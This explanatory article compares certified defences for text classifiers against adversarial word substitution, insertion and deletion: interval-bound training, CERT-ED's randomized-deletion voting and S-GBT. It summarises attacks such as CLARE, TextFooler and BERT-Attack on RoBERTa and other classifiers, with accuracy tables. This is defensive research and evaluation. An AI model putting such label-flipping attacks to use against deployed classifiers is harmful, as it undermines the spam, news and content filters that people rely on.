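In an invented example, a classifier represents each word by two numbers, a and b, adds up 2a − b over the words of a text, and labels the text "positive" if the total is above 0. Given the text "great plot", an attacker may replace "great" with "good" or "fine", and "plot" with "story".

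| Word | a | b | 2a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| good | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| fine | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| plot | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| story | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The method notes only the range of each number at each position. For the first word, a lies between 0.5 and 1.0 and b between 0.1 and 0.6, so 2a − b is at least

2 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4.

The second word's lowest possible value is 2 × 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.1. The total is therefore at least 0.3, so the classifier must label all six versions of the text "positive".

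This limit is cautious because the value 0.4 combines the a of "fine" with the b of "great", and no permitted word has both. The true minimum is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. If the classifier required a total above 0.5, all six versions would still be classified as positive, but the interval method couldn't prove it.

For such a simple classifier, one could add up the lowest value at each position. A neural network combines the words, so the effect of replacing one depends on the others. Jia and colleagues calculate a range for every number in the first layer, use those ranges to calculate the next layer's, and continue to the final score. Each step can make the calculated range wider than the true one, and in a deep network the final range may be too wide to prove anything.

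They therefore train the network to keep the ranges narrow. If f is the ordinary training error and u is the upper limit on the error over all permitted versions, training minimises

(1 − κ) f + κ u,

where κ sets the weight given to the worst case. They also let the network adjust its word vectors so that the ranges fit the synonyms more closely. Without that adjustment, no convolutional network reached more than 52.2% certified accuracy on the reviews they used for development.

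| Training of the convolutional network (IMDB) | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Random copies | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

Interval training leaves only eight of the 1,000 test reviews undecided, so a better search for substitutions could succeed on at most eight more. For the network trained with random copies, the true accuracy under attack could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%.

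This robustness came with a drop in ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81%. Each round of training took two to four times as long as usual. After training, Jia and colleagues computed 1,000 certificates in five seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours on the same reviews.

### When the synonym set is wrong

A certificate covers only the replacements in its set, so it doesn't apply if an attacker finds a good synonym outside it. Jia and colleagues build their set from the genetic attack's neighbour lists, with a somewhat different language-model filter. About half of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary seem to have no permitted neighbours. Insertions and mergers are also outside the set, so the certificate gives no guarantee against CLARE.

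The opposite error is worse. If the set for "good" includes "bad", a valid certificate that the classifier labels "The food was good" as positive also proves that it mislabels "The food was bad" as positive.

Jia and colleagues considered treating all neighbouring words as the same word, but chains of neighbours would have put 19,122 words into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They avoid such chains by allowing each original word to be replaced only once.

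That rule doesn't ensure that each individual replacement is a good one. Jia and colleagues rely on Alzantot and colleagues' finding that human readers kept the original labels, but Morris and colleagues' readers gave the genetic attack's texts a low average rating for preserving the meaning. That rating suggests that some of Jia and colleagues' certificates cover a wrong label. It doesn't show how many, because a text can keep its label even if its meaning changes, and because Jia and colleagues changed the filters.

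### Voting over randomly deleted copies

CERT-ED needs no synonym set. It guarantees that a label will stay the same after any r edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word. It makes many copies of a text, deletes each word of each copy with a fixed probability p, and has a classifier label what is left of each. It then outputs the most common label. The classifier was trained on texts with words deleted, so it can often recognise a topic from a few remaining words.

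An edit can affect only the copies that keep the edited word. If p = 0.9, a replaced word remains in only 10% of the copies. If r words are replaced, a share pʳ of the copies contains none of them, so at most a share 1 − pʳ of the votes can change. In the worst case, all these votes move from the leading label to the second.

Let μ₁ be a lower limit on the leading label's share of the vote and μ₂ an upper limit on the second label's share. The leading label stays ahead if

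μ₁ − μ₂ > 2(1 − pʳ).

Suppose the vote shares are 90% and 10%, and p = 0.9. Four edits can change at most 34.4% of the votes, so the leading label keeps at least 55.6%. Five edits can change up to 41.0%, which could reverse the result, so the certified radius is 4. *CERT-ED* proves that insertions and deletions are no more dangerous than replacements, so the same radius covers any mixture of the three.

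The guarantee holds with 95% confidence for each text because the shares come from a random sample of copies. The results in the table use RoBERTa as the underlying classifier.

| Dataset | Average words | Deletion probability | Accuracy without CERT-ED | Accuracy with CERT-ED | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
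| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

At p = 0.9, the formula allows a radius of at most 6, even if every copy gets the same label. Deleting more words raises this limit but leaves less text to classify. On AG News, a deletion probability of 99% reduced accuracy to 25%, no better than guessing among the four topics.

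These guarantees are modest compared with the changes attacks make. In Li and colleagues' tests, CLARE changed about three words in an average AG News story, one more than the median radius. When CLARE merges "the chipmaker" into "Qualcomm", that single change counts as two edits, a deletion and a replacement.

The paper therefore also reports direct attacks on CERT-ED, this time with a deletion probability of 90%. It compares CERT-ED with RanMASK, which masks random words instead of deleting them and whose guarantee covers only word replacements. The table gives accuracy on AG News.

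| Classifier | No attack | CLARE | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | 94.5% | 29.5% | 29.0% | 22.1% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 77.3% | 45.1% | 48.5% |
| CERT-ED | 92.0% | 67.9% | 54.4% | 56.1% |

Both methods helped against all three attacks. RanMASK seems to resist CLARE better, but CLARE had much more opportunity to find a weakness in CERT-ED. Each attack had ten minutes per text, and CERT-ED processes queries about three times as fast as RanMASK, so CLARE made about twice as many queries to CERT-ED.

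It also came close to the limit of 10,000 queries, averaging 8,891 against CERT-ED, and the paper counts an attack that runs out of time or queries as a failure. On the satirical news stories, every CLARE attack on CERT-ED and RanMASK ran out of time. Both classifiers were therefore as accurate under attack as they were without it, but this shows only that the attacks were too slow.

A certificate that doesn't rely on a synonym set can still cover edits that change the correct label. "This is not a good film" and "This is a good film" are one edit apart, so a radius of 1 for either sentence guarantees that the classifier gives both the same label, despite their opposite meanings. The paper acknowledges that a few edits can change the meaning in some tasks, and sentiment classification is the clearest case. These guarantees are better suited to classifying spam and news topics, where the evidence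 for the label is usually spread over many words.

### "Certified" accuracy in S-GBT

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, return to word substitution. Their training method limits how quickly a network's output can change and also how quickly that rate of change can itself vary. Let δⱼ be the change in the j-th input number when an attacker replaces words. If Mⱼ bounds the output's first derivative for that number and Tⱼₖ bounds the second derivative for each pair of numbers, the output can change by at most

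Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

Training adds a penalty for large values of M and T. An earlier method, GBM, penalises only M.

Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" for a convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions on ten topics. This figure is the share of 1,000 texts that kept their correct label under a particle swarm attack, so a stronger search might lower it. It doesn't come from a certificate, although the inequality could serve as the basis of one.

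The 1,000 texts also include only ones that the network had classified correctly beforehand. Multiplying the result by the network's ordinary accuracy gives an estimate for all texts, which the last column shows.

| Dataset | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Correct labels that survived | Correct under attack, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! Answers | GBM | 72.8% | 67.3% | 49.0% |
| | S-GBT | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
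| IMDB | GBM | 90.2% | 84.3% | 76.0% |
| | S-GBT | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% |

On Yahoo! Answers, S-GBT's lead shrinks from 23.4 points to about eight. On IMDB it falls behind GBM because it misclassifies many more reviews before any attack. S-GBT stays ahead on both datasets when the classifier is a recurrent network.

Bouri and colleagues tested S-GBT only on these two older kinds of network and only against attacks that replace words. They left attacks that change a text's length, such as deleting words, to future work. S-GBT has therefore not been shown to protect a classifier against CLARE's insertions and mergers.
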